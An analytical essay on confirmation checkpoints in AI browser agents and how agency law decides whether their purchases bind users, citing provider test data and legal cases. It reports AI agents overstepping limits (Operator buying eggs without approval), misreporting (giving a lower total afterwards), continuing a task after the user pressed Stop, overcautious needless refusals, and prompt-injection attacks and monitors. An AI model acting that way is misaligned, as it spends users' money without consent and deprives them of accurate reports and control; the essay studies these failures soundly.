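# Confirmation Checkpoints in AI Agents and the Limits of Their Authority

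## What a confirmation checkpoint is and what the law means by authority

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user by acting on websites, applications or files. A confirmation checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop and get the user's approval before taking a particular action, such as paying, submitting a form, sending a message or deleting a file. OpenAI built checkpoints into Operator, an agent it released in January 2025 that used a web browser by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Other companies' browser agents pause in much the same way. At each checkpoint, the agent shows an approval request, a message that describes the action and lets the user choose whether to proceed or stop.

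People often describe the pause as a limit on the agent's "authority". That word has a fairly exact meaning in agency law, the body of rules about one person acting for another, and applying it to software takes some work.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a burr coffee grinder for under $100, delivered by Friday. The agent searches a merchant's site, compares a few models, puts one in the cart, goes to checkout and fills in the delivery address. The software repeats the same loop on each page. In Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, the assistant takes a screenshot on the user's machine and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the law firm Cooley's account of a case discussed below.

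The last page shows a total of $94.60 and a button marked "Place order". The agent stops here, and an approval request appears in its own window with the item, the merchant and the price. The user clicks to approve, the agent clicks "Place order", and the merchant records the sale and charges the saved card.

The checkpoint falls between the completed checkout page and the click that submits it. Until that click, the user can cancel at no cost. In an ordinary online purchase, the buyer makes the one decisive click, which the law firm Proskauer notes can serve as the buyer's electronic signature. With an AI agent, there are two clicks. The user's click goes to the provider, the company that builds and runs the agent, while the agent's click goes to the merchant, who will usually know nothing of the earlier exchange between the user and the provider. Much of the legal difficulty comes from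 that split.

Confirmation checkpoints raise three legal questions. Does a rule that the agent must ask before paying limit its authority, so that a payment made without asking would not bind the user? Does a user who approves a payment take on responsibility that would otherwise rest with the provider? Does an approval count if the user never read the request? Proskauer expects disputes over hasty approvals. Users who grow used to a tool may approve purchases without checking them, then try to void the deal or shift the loss to the developer.

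### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard American statement of the rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements summarize judge-made law and are not legislation, but courts often follow them. Section 1.01 defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, manifests assent that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. A manifestation is any words or conduct that convey a person's consent or intention to another.

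Under Section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the act, based on the principal's manifestations to the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m., says to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The employer never mentioned FedEx or a budget, but the paper concludes that the assistant probably had authority because the urgency and the lack of direction made the choice a reasonable reading of the instruction. Lawyers call this implied authority, which is part of actual authority.

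A stated limit changes the result. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) suppose that the principal had capped the cost at $100 and the agent spent $150. If the overspending fell outside the agent's authority, the agent would owe the $50 difference. The boundary is much harder to place in a real case they mention, in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. A shopper who asks for eggs presumably wants a good price, but during a shortage it is not obvious whether the shopper would rather pay far too much or go without.

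Apparent authority, in section 2.03, protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a whiskey bar whose manager curates the menu. A distributor who sells the manager a case of non-alcoholic spirits can hold the bar to the order if the distributor reasonably believed the manager was speaking for the bar. In the example, the manager tells the distributor about this authority, but the manager's word alone is not enough. The belief must trace back to something the owner did, such as putting the manager in charge of purchasing and letting suppliers see it. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable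 belief that traces back to the principal, held by the agent in actual authority and by the third party in apparent authority.

Apparent authority can therefore be broader than actual authority, for instance where the owner has privately set a limit the distributor doesn't know about. Courts in the Commonwealth tradition often call apparent authority "ostensible" authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which uses that term, lists the usual defenses of a principal who wants to escape a deal, which are that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its limits. Users of AI agents could readily make a version of either argument.

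### Why software is not a legal agent

The Restatement's definition requires two persons. Comment e to section 1.04 states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them. Under the comment, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and partnership, also writes that a machine cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

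Desai and Riedl give two reasons for the rule beyond the definition. Agency requires consent on both sides, and software cannot consent. The law also disciplines agents by threatening them with personal liability, lost pay and damages for disloyalty, which does not work on a program. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for understanding the problems AI agents create, such as those of discretionary authority and loyalty, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

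Some scholars would use the term "agent" more loosely. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals. In practice, this differs less from the Restatement than it sounds, because under either approach a court looks for a person behind the program.

### Three routes to binding the user

A program's act can bind its user if the program is the user's tool, if the provider is the user's legal agent, or if a statute attributes the act to the user.

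The tool route follows directly from the Restatement's comment. Its best-known illustration is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind other courts, and it was based on negligent misrepresentation, not contract. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site for its own purposes, which makes the case easier than one about a consumer who rents an agent from a provider.

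In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a contract dispute over trades made by software. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote about ten bitcoin for one ether whenever the exchange it traded on could not supply enough market prices. In April 2017 a fault at that exchange, which Quoine ran, cut off the prices, and B2C2's software sold ether at roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and later argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. Because a program cannot have knowledge, the judges examined what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. The majority found that he did not have the kind of knowledge that would justify undoing the trades, and held Quoine in breach of contract.

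That reasoning suited programs that always gave the same output for the same input, but it fits a browser agent less well. The user of the coffee-grinder agent wrote one sentence, and the provider trained the system that interpreted it, so no single programmer's intentions settle the matter.

American courts have begun to apply the tool idea to AI agents. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that barred Perplexity's assistant from shopping on Amazon for users. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Cooley reports that the panel held that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the software's help. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and covers only those two statutes. The judges left room for a different result if an agent is more autonomous or its servers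 contact the merchant directly.

The court rejected a further bid by Amazon on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on December 1 that a trial judge had trimmed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about the iPhone and iPad version proceed. *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the lawyer's blog internetcases, argues for asking whether the provider designed the software to produce the result that gives rise to liability, rather than how autonomous the software is, because autonomy will only increase. On this view, a provider that designed it to do so may be liable for the act even though a user started it.

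On the provider route, the company is the legal agent. A corporation is a legal person, so the objection that software is not one doesn't apply. Stern and Greenwood think a customer could argue that the provider had agreed to act on the customer's behalf, and that a court would look at the terms of service and at how the customer set up and instructed the system. If the argument succeeded, sections 8.01 and 8.09 of the Restatement would require the provider to be loyal to the customer, act within its actual authority and obey lawful instructions.

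It would also mean that the provider's acts within that authority bound the customer. Acts beyond it could also bind the customer if the customer later accepted them, which lawyers call ratification. Stern and Greenwood found some providers whose terms already declare an agency relationship, and suggest that others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors. That label would not rule out agency, since an independent contractor can also be an agent, as a lawyer is for a client. It would be harder to prove that the provider consented to act for each user under that user's control, because its terms may describe only a software service.

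The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it; New York has its own electronic signature law. Section 9 makes an electronic record or signature attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner. Its legal effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. The drafters' comments give three examples of orders attributable to a person: the person types their name on an emailed purchase order, an employee types the person's name with authority, or a computer the person has programmed reorders stock when inventory runs low.

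Section 14 deals with "electronic agents", UETA's term for programs that initiate actions or respond to records without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one if the person does something they were free to refuse and knew, or had reason to know, would cause the program to complete the deal. Ordinary contract law supplies the terms. A purchase can therefore be a contract without a pause for human confirmation, and the merchant's sale of the coffee grinder could stand even if the agent had never stopped.

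But section 14 removes only one objection, that no human intended this particular contract. It leaves open whose contract it is. The federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, makes the gap explicit, since it protects contracts that electronic agents form only so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA's drafters wrote that the necessary intention flows from the programming and use of the machine. Proskauer points out the trouble with that phrase: with an AI agent, one party programs and another uses, and their intentions can diverge. Its example is a developer that programs its tool to buy from a preferred e-commerce partner even when that seller's offer is not the best value for the user. (UETA section 10 has separate rules for some errors.)

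The term "authority" is useful on every route, but it applies in its strict sense only on the provider route, where under section 2.01 it depends on what the provider reasonably believed the user wanted. A tool has no authority to exceed, but the user's instructions still distinguish the acts the user directed from the tool's malfunctions, and that distinction matters to any claim against the provider. Under UETA, the same instructions are evidence of whether the order was the user's act and what effect it should have. A setting such as "ask me before you pay" can therefore be an instruction to a legal agent, the configuration of a tool, or a fact relevant to attribution.

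Apparent authority is harder to apply to AI agents, because the Restatement's rules assume that the actor is a person. Even so, a merchant can point to the user's own acts, since the user logged in, saved a card and started the agent.

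## How deployed agents decide when to stop and ask

A user who turns on "ask me before you pay" relies on the product to recognize a payment and hold it back. In some agents, the AI model does this by following a written rule. In others, a separate program can block the click until the user answers. Many agents combine the two, and the providers' documents don't always make clear which one is being used.

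### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The design begins with a policy that sorts what an agent might do, such as the one in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the product. OpenAI separated tasks, the goals a user sets, from actions, the steps the model takes to reach them. It sorted both by how much they could harm the user or other people and how easily someone could undo that harm. In its example, a user wants new shoes. Searching for shoes and opening the checkout page do no harm. Completing the purchase could leave the user with the wrong pair, so the policy required a safeguard there, as it did for sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

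On some websites, Operator also required the user to watch. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused until they came back. OpenAI called this watch mode and used it on email services, where it saw a higher risk that the agent would accidentally share sensitive information. Such a leak can happen at almost any step, such as when the agent copies a detail from an email into a search box on another site, which a checkpoint on the "Send" button would miss.

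Operator refused the riskiest tasks outright, such as trading stocks or carrying out banking transactions, even when the user asked for them. On a synthetic set of tasks that it should have refused, it refused 94%.

The remaining option is to hand the browser to the user. Operator's users had to solve CAPTCHAs themselves. OpenAI later merged Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, and the help page *ChatGPT agent* describes the handover when a site requires a login. The agent pauses and prompts the user to take over its browser. It captures no screenshots while the user types, which keeps the password away from the model. The user then gives control back. Cookies persist between sessions, so a site may keep the agent signed in for later tasks without a new handover.

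A handover is legally simpler than an approval. When the user personally clicks "Place order", the only click to interpret is the user's own. A handover is less convenient, though, because the user has to be there and do the work.

### Confirm the order, not the cart

OpenAI did not publish the exact text of Operator's system prompt, which the provider places ahead of the user's messages to set out how the model should behave. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained it within days of the launch, and Willison (2025) reproduced parts of it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The prompt required Operator to get a final confirmation before the last step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. It also ruled out earlier interruptions: "Do not confirm before adding items to a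 cart, or other intermediate steps."

Asking late lets the agent describe the order it is about to place, because the item, price and address are settled by the last page. Google's *Computer Use*, a technical guide for developers who build agents on Gemini models, recommends the same timing. Its sample instructions have the agent enter all the necessary information and then stop before the final, irreversible click.

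The written rule works only if the model recognizes the last step. Many shops put a "Buy now" button, which skips the cart, beside "Add to cart". An agent that treats both as intermediate steps will place an order without asking.

Operator's instructions contained a second kind of checkpoint, aimed at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page or message and the agent wrongly follows it as an instruction. Operator had to confirm with the user before following any instruction it found in an email or on a website. This rule is also hard for the model to follow, because an injection succeeds when the model fails to recognize the planted text as foreign.

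### How often the agents asked

OpenAI first measured how often the model went wrong with no safeguards at all. It ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe:

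- an email that went to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

One hundred prompts is a small sample. Five serious errors in 100 fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

It then tested the finished product on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, measuring confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks. Operator averaged 92%, so about one time in twelve it went ahead without asking. A miss is more likely in longer tasks. If a task contains three actions that need approval and the misses are independent, the agent will ask all three times in only 78% of cases.

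In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with a version of o3 further trained on when to confirm and when to refuse. An addendum to the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new model scored 94% on the same test and 100% on its financial transactions. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent two months later. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an overall recall of 91.0%, with 100% on financial transactions, 100% on changes to permissions such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% on high-stakes communications.

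The drop from 94% to 91.0% probably does not reflect worse performance. The same document lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, below the 92% and 94% that OpenAI first reported, so the test or its scoring seems to have changed. OpenAI also calls the 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, which apparently means the grader marked a miss where the agent had behaved correctly.

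The perfect scores on payments matter most for the legal questions, and they are good evidence that the training focused on the right area. They don't establish that an agent never pays without asking. OpenAI didn't say how many payment tasks there were. If payments were a category of average size in the 607-task set, there were about 30, and 30 successes in a row are consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Shopping sites also vary more than a test set does, and the $31.43 order of eggs described earlier went through without the shopper's approval.

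### What recall leaves out

Recall is the share of actions needing approval that the agent asked about, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Suppose that 100 actions need approval and the agent asks about 92 of them, but also about 300 harmless ones. Its recall is 92%, but the user has to answer 392 requests, fewer than a quarter of which were necessary. Precision, the share of requests that were necessary, measures this problem. OpenAI reported no precision figure with its recall results.

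OpenAI did track needless refusals, a problem equivalent to needless confirmation requests. Operator's first version was deliberately cautious, and on a standard test of harmless requests it avoided a needless refusal only 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. On a separate set of agent tasks, needless refusals fell from 30% with the first Operator to 13% with the o3 version. Needless refusals annoy people immediately and lead to complaints, while needless confirmation requests gradually teach people to click through them.

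Recall measures whether the agent asks for confirmation, not whether the user then spots the mistake. OpenAI's claim about the benefit of checkpoints depends on users doing so. The company wrote that it reduced the risk of model mistakes mainly through confirmations, which cut the risk by about 90%, but it did not explain how it arrived at that number. If Operator asked 92% of the time and confirmations produced the whole reduction, users would have had to catch about 98% of the errors it asked them about.

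It is hard to believe that users would have caught the five serious errors in the 100-prompt trial. A user might well notice an unfamiliar name in the "To" line, but a medication reminder set for the wrong day looks just like a correct one, and the user would have to remember the right date and check it. The 90% looks more like an estimate of how many errors were shown to the user for confirmation than of how many the user stopped.

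### Confirmation rules as editable text

By 2026 OpenAI was presenting the written confirmation policy as a feature of its models. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to follow OpenAI's platform policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that a developer (a company that builds its own product on the model) can supply. In both ChatGPT and the version for developers, OpenAI provides the confirmation policy in the system message, where Operator's rule had also been.

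OpenAI said it chose the arrangement so that it could update the policy quickly when it finds a problem and developers could adapt the policy to their products. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on financial transactions, 98% on high-stakes communication and 94% on general confirmation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had the same scores except for 100% on high-stakes communication. The general confirmation score had barely changed since the o3 version of Operator, although the tests may not be the same.

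Two shopping agents can run on the same model but stop to ask at different points because their developers wrote different policies. A provider can also change overnight what its agent asks about, even if the user's settings and habits stay the same. Anyone who needs to know which rule applied to a disputed order will need the policy text from the day of the order.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the best evidence so far on how much a written confirmation policy changes an agent's behavior. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, sales, project management and web browsing. It made the tasks tricky with ambiguous instructions, near-identical files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions and counted bad outcomes, such as unauthorized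 payments. The table gives the rates of these outcomes for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (data sent where it should not go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
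| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy, a few paragraphs of text, removed about four fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions. Most of Astra's improvement came from the model itself. The policy lowered its unauthorized transaction rate from 6.8% to 4.3% and did not reduce its data leaks. Users get the policy by default, and with it Astra's transaction rate was close to the 4.6% of GPT-5.6 Terra, a model in the same family as Sol.

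These tests measure something closer to what users care about than recall does, because an agent gets no credit for asking if the wrong thing happens anyway. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary purchase goes wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a test of asking before payments, yet a later and better model still made unauthorized payments when the situation was confusing enough.

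### Agents that work while the user is away

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the same document. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email and Slack, and often delegates to other agents. Dots are meant to work unsupervised, so watch mode makes little sense for them, and a person who is asleep or in a meeting can't answer their requests promptly.

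OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and ranked it higher among the model's instructions than the default policy ranks in Codex, its coding agent. On a harder selection of the workplace tests, severe misbehavior was rare in both products and slightly rarer in dots, at 0.84%.

Before release, human testers attacking dots found gaps in how the agents sought confirmation and handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI revised the policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. In some of these scenarios, the user had told the dot never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. So OpenAI's policy can apparently override a user who tries to switch the checkpoints off, at least for some actions.

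In an automated test of dots, OpenAI sent 100 simulated agents 500 emails each. An attacking model that had been given the confirmation policy wrote about a third of the emails, and none of its 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user.

Dots did worse when nobody stated the limits outright. In one test, OpenAI changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. Dots handled 45 of 49 such episodes correctly, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. In another, a dot worked through a series of related tasks, and the limits often changed between tasks without the user saying so. The dot had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions, common sense and the confirmation policy. OpenAI found no severe violations, but it flagged moderate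 ones in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Typical examples were carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. Letting the model reason longer improved the result in the longer series.

A confirmation policy can make an agent stop and ask only when the agent thinks it may be exceeding its instructions, so an agent that has misjudged the scope of its task has no reason to do so.

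### How Anthropic and Google draw the lines

Providers differ on when an agent should ask for confirmation and when it should refuse, most visibly for purchases. The table compares ChatGPT agent with two agents that work inside the Chrome browser, one from Anthropic and one from Google.

| Action | ChatGPT agent | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a purchase | Asks first | Prohibited in every mode | May ask the user to take over |
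| Sending an email or message | Asks first | Depends on the mode the user picks | Aims to ask first |
| Signing in to a site | User takes over the browser | Asks before entering sensitive information | Asks before using saved passwords |
| Moving money between accounts | Trained to refuse | Prohibited in every mode | May ask the user to take over |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. In the automatic mode, Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe, and pauses for the user only when needed. In the third mode, Claude doesn't pause for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically. The automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*.

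Anthropic prohibits purchases, trades, account creation and permanent deletions whichever mode the user chooses. It also requires explicit permission before Claude changes permission settings, grants authorizations or types potentially sensitive information into a website. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the mode in which Claude never pauses to ask. The guide leaves unclear whether Claude may type a user's address into a form after the user has skipped all approvals.

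Google relies more on showing users a plan and handing control back to them. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini first shows the user a plan and starts the task once the user approves it. Gemini aims to ask again before it sends communications, changes the user's data, submits web forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. It may ask the user to take over to finalize a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account.

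Google says only that Gemini "may ask" or "aims to ask", and it warns on the same page that Gemini might complete a purchase without the user's permission. It also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

Pressing "Stop" does not always cancel an agent's task. Google's Gemini Spark assistant can run a browsing feature on the user's computer. If the user presses "Stop" in the browser's side panel, Gemini tries to work out how to continue the task, possibly in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a separate "Stop" in the assistant's text box.

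### The model's judgment and the software around it

Nearly all the test results above measure one mechanism, in which the model reads a rule and decides for itself whether an action falls under it. If it wrongly decides that the rule doesn't apply, the agent carries on without asking. Training and clearer instructions make this error less common, but the model alone still decides when to ask.

Written instructions alone are also weaker against an attacker. OpenAI tested the first Operator on 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios with no protection, 47% with only added instructions, and 23% with the full set of changes to the model. The rate for the o3 version was 20%. Astra is far more resistant, but in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks still had an 8.5% chance per scenario of succeeding at least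 once in 15 attempts with safeguards on.

Other checkpoints sit outside the model that does the browsing. Some use a second model. Operator had a monitor that read the screen and paused the agent if it saw something suspicious. In Chrome, Google uses a separate model, isolated from the content of web pages, to vet the agent's proposed actions. Planted text on a page can't speak to it directly. It can still misjudge an action, so it makes a missed checkpoint less likely without ruling one out. (Codex has a related mechanism called Auto-review, in which a second model can stand in for the user's approval.)

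Software can also follow a fixed rule that involves no judgment, such as a blocklist of websites. Watch mode is close to this because it pauses the agent when the user leaves, regardless of the model's assessment, although something still has to identify the sites where it applies. Fixed rules are dependable but crude. They can recognize a bank's web address, but they can't easily tell from an unfamiliar shop's code which button completes the order. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome combines fixed and model-based checks to trigger its requests for confirmation before payments, messages, password sign-ins and visits to banking or medical sites.

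When another company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, the model proposes each action and the developer's code carries it out, as OpenAI's *Computer use* guide explains. Google's model works the same way. The developer can therefore add a hard stop by having the code wait for a person's answer before it clicks.

Google's own safety system labels an agent's proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. If the action needs confirmation, the developer's program must ask the user and report back. Developers can switch off some of the categories that trigger a request, though Google warns that the system may still ask. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025).

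Google's system determines when an action needs confirmation, but the developer's program must request it, and Google's system receives only what that program reports. In Google's sample code, the function that is supposed to obtain the user's approval prints a message and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an agent that reported approval every time without obtaining it. The model card also allows the confirmation to come from "a developer or user", so a recorded approval may not be the user's.

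These differences affect what a court can infer from a completed order. If a program outside the model holds back every payment until the user clicks, and the program works, the order is good evidence that the user approved. If the only safeguard is a rule that the model applies, the order is much weaker evidence, since the model may have failed to apply it. The provider would then need a record of the confirmation request and the user's answer. One way to prove attribution under section 9 of UETA is to show how well a security procedure works. A provider or merchant who wanted to rely on a checkpoint in that way would have to show that the agent could not get around it.

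A written rule also leaves the agent able to do more than it is allowed to do, whereas a lock takes that ability away. Agency law's rules on authority exist largely for agents who, like the whiskey bar's manager, can do more than their principals allow. An agent that can't complete a payment without the user's click rarely exceeds its authority in this way.

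## Whether a checkpoint narrows the agent's authority

A user can't tell from the screen whether a lock prevents an agent from paying or the agent only has written instructions not to pay without asking. In both cases, the agent fills the cart, stops and shows a message. The difference becomes clear when an agent buys something without asking and the user doesn't want to pay for it.

A checkpoint can be a technical limit on what the agent can do. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside ChatGPT. Its payment tokens worked only for a specific amount and merchant, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, parental controls also debut*. An agent with a $95 token can't spend $150, whatever the model outputs. Users can set a cruder limit by withholding their payment details. Willison (2025) advised Operator's first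 users to supply them only at checkout and wipe the session straight afterwards.

A checkpoint can also be a legal limit on what the agent may do. If a shopper gives an assistant a credit card and says "call me before you pay," the assistant is able to use the card without calling but has no authority to do so.

A checkpoint can instead be a safety feature that has no effect on the dealings between the user and the merchant. OpenAI presented Operator's confirmations as protection against the model's mistakes. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a survey of shopping agents by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also classes confirmation prompts as error prevention. Similarly, a car's lane-departure alarm may prevent a crash, but it has no bearing on who had the right of way.

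One message can do all three jobs, so it is easy to mistake a setting for a legal limit. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a system that records a user's permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies. The record does not establish whether the user agreed to an unfamiliar merchant, a bundled subscription or a premium substitute.

### The $31.43 grocery order

The best-documented failure of a checkpoint is the egg order mentioned earlier, which technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He gave Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

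Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19. The other $18.24 was a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. Operator never asked for approval. It reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

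### What "find" authorized

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it in context, given the agent's duty of loyalty.

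Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) illustrates the rule with an agent who agrees to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but may not sell the principal's house. In another example, from the Restatement, a man hires an agent to contract for some first-edition gaming books. The agent may sign the purchase agreement because such books are bought by contract.

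Examples like that support a strong argument that a checkpoint doesn't narrow authority, because anyone who delegates a purchase also delegates the steps that complete it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) summarizes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging. The court held that accepting those terms was incidental to the roofers' job, so the terms bound the homeowners.

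Payment is much more central to a purchase than an arbitration clause. If a user says "buy the coffee grinder", clicking "Place order" does what the user asked. On this argument, the approval request is a courtesy, and skipping it deprives the user of a chance to reconsider but doesn't make the purchase unauthorized.

A principal can, however, hold back any step, even one that follows naturally from the rest. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* treats authority as layered, with separate permissions to browse, compare, negotiate, spend, accept terms, renew or substitute. There is good reason to hold back spending in particular, because the full price often appears only on the last page. Fees made up more than half of Fowler's bill. Authority to buy also has limits. In a variation on the gaming-book example, the seller adds a clause requiring arbitration over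 unrelated bullying in junior high school, and the agent has no authority to sign that contract.

Both arguments assume that the user asked for a purchase, and Fowler did not. The best argument that his request included one is that he mentioned eggs he could "have delivered", supplied an address and logins, and let Operator fill a cart. But Operator needed the address and logins to compare delivered prices, and he let it fill the cart, on a different site, only to check a price. A human assistant who had seen eggs for $5.99 and came back with a receipt for $31.43 would have a hard time claiming to have followed the instruction.

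Operator therefore had no actual authority to buy, because the user's instruction was to "find". This would have been true even if Operator had never had a checkpoint. The checkpoint was a safeguard, and it failed when Operator did not ask for confirmation.

The same reasoning applies to the provider route, where a court would ask what OpenAI reasonably understood, and to the tool route, where it would ask whether Fowler directed the purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) noted that courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems.

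### Where the rule about asking comes from

If the user instead asks for the $100 coffee grinder and the agent orders it without asking for confirmation, the agent's actual authority depends on who required it to ask.

The clearest limit is the user's own instruction to "ask me before you buy". That is a manifestation by the principal, so the agent has actual authority to fill the cart but not to complete the purchase without approval. The words "buy a grinder" don't override this limit, since nobody could reasonably think a user who reserved the decision wanted an unapproved purchase.

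A user can give one instruction that requires checkpoints in all tasks. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, a help page for its browser, invites users to write "approval checkpoints" into their custom instructions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" setting for connected apps. If the model loses track of the instruction during a long task, that doesn't make it reasonable to believe the instruction never existed, because the provider has still received it.

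An agent's best excuse for skipping a checkpoint is that circumstances have changed. Suppose a user asked to approve the purchase of a grinder, but now only one is left, the sale ends at midnight and the user is asleep. The agent should still wait, even though the user would probably rather have the grinder. The user already wanted it when reserving the decision, and anyone who keeps the final say will sometimes miss a bargain.

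The user's conduct can erode the limit, though. DeMott notes in *Ratification* that, under a comment to section 2.02, it matters whether the principal knew of similar past actions and acquiesced in them. A user who asked for a checkpoint and then let five unapproved orders pass without complaint has given the provider some reason to think the rule no longer applies.

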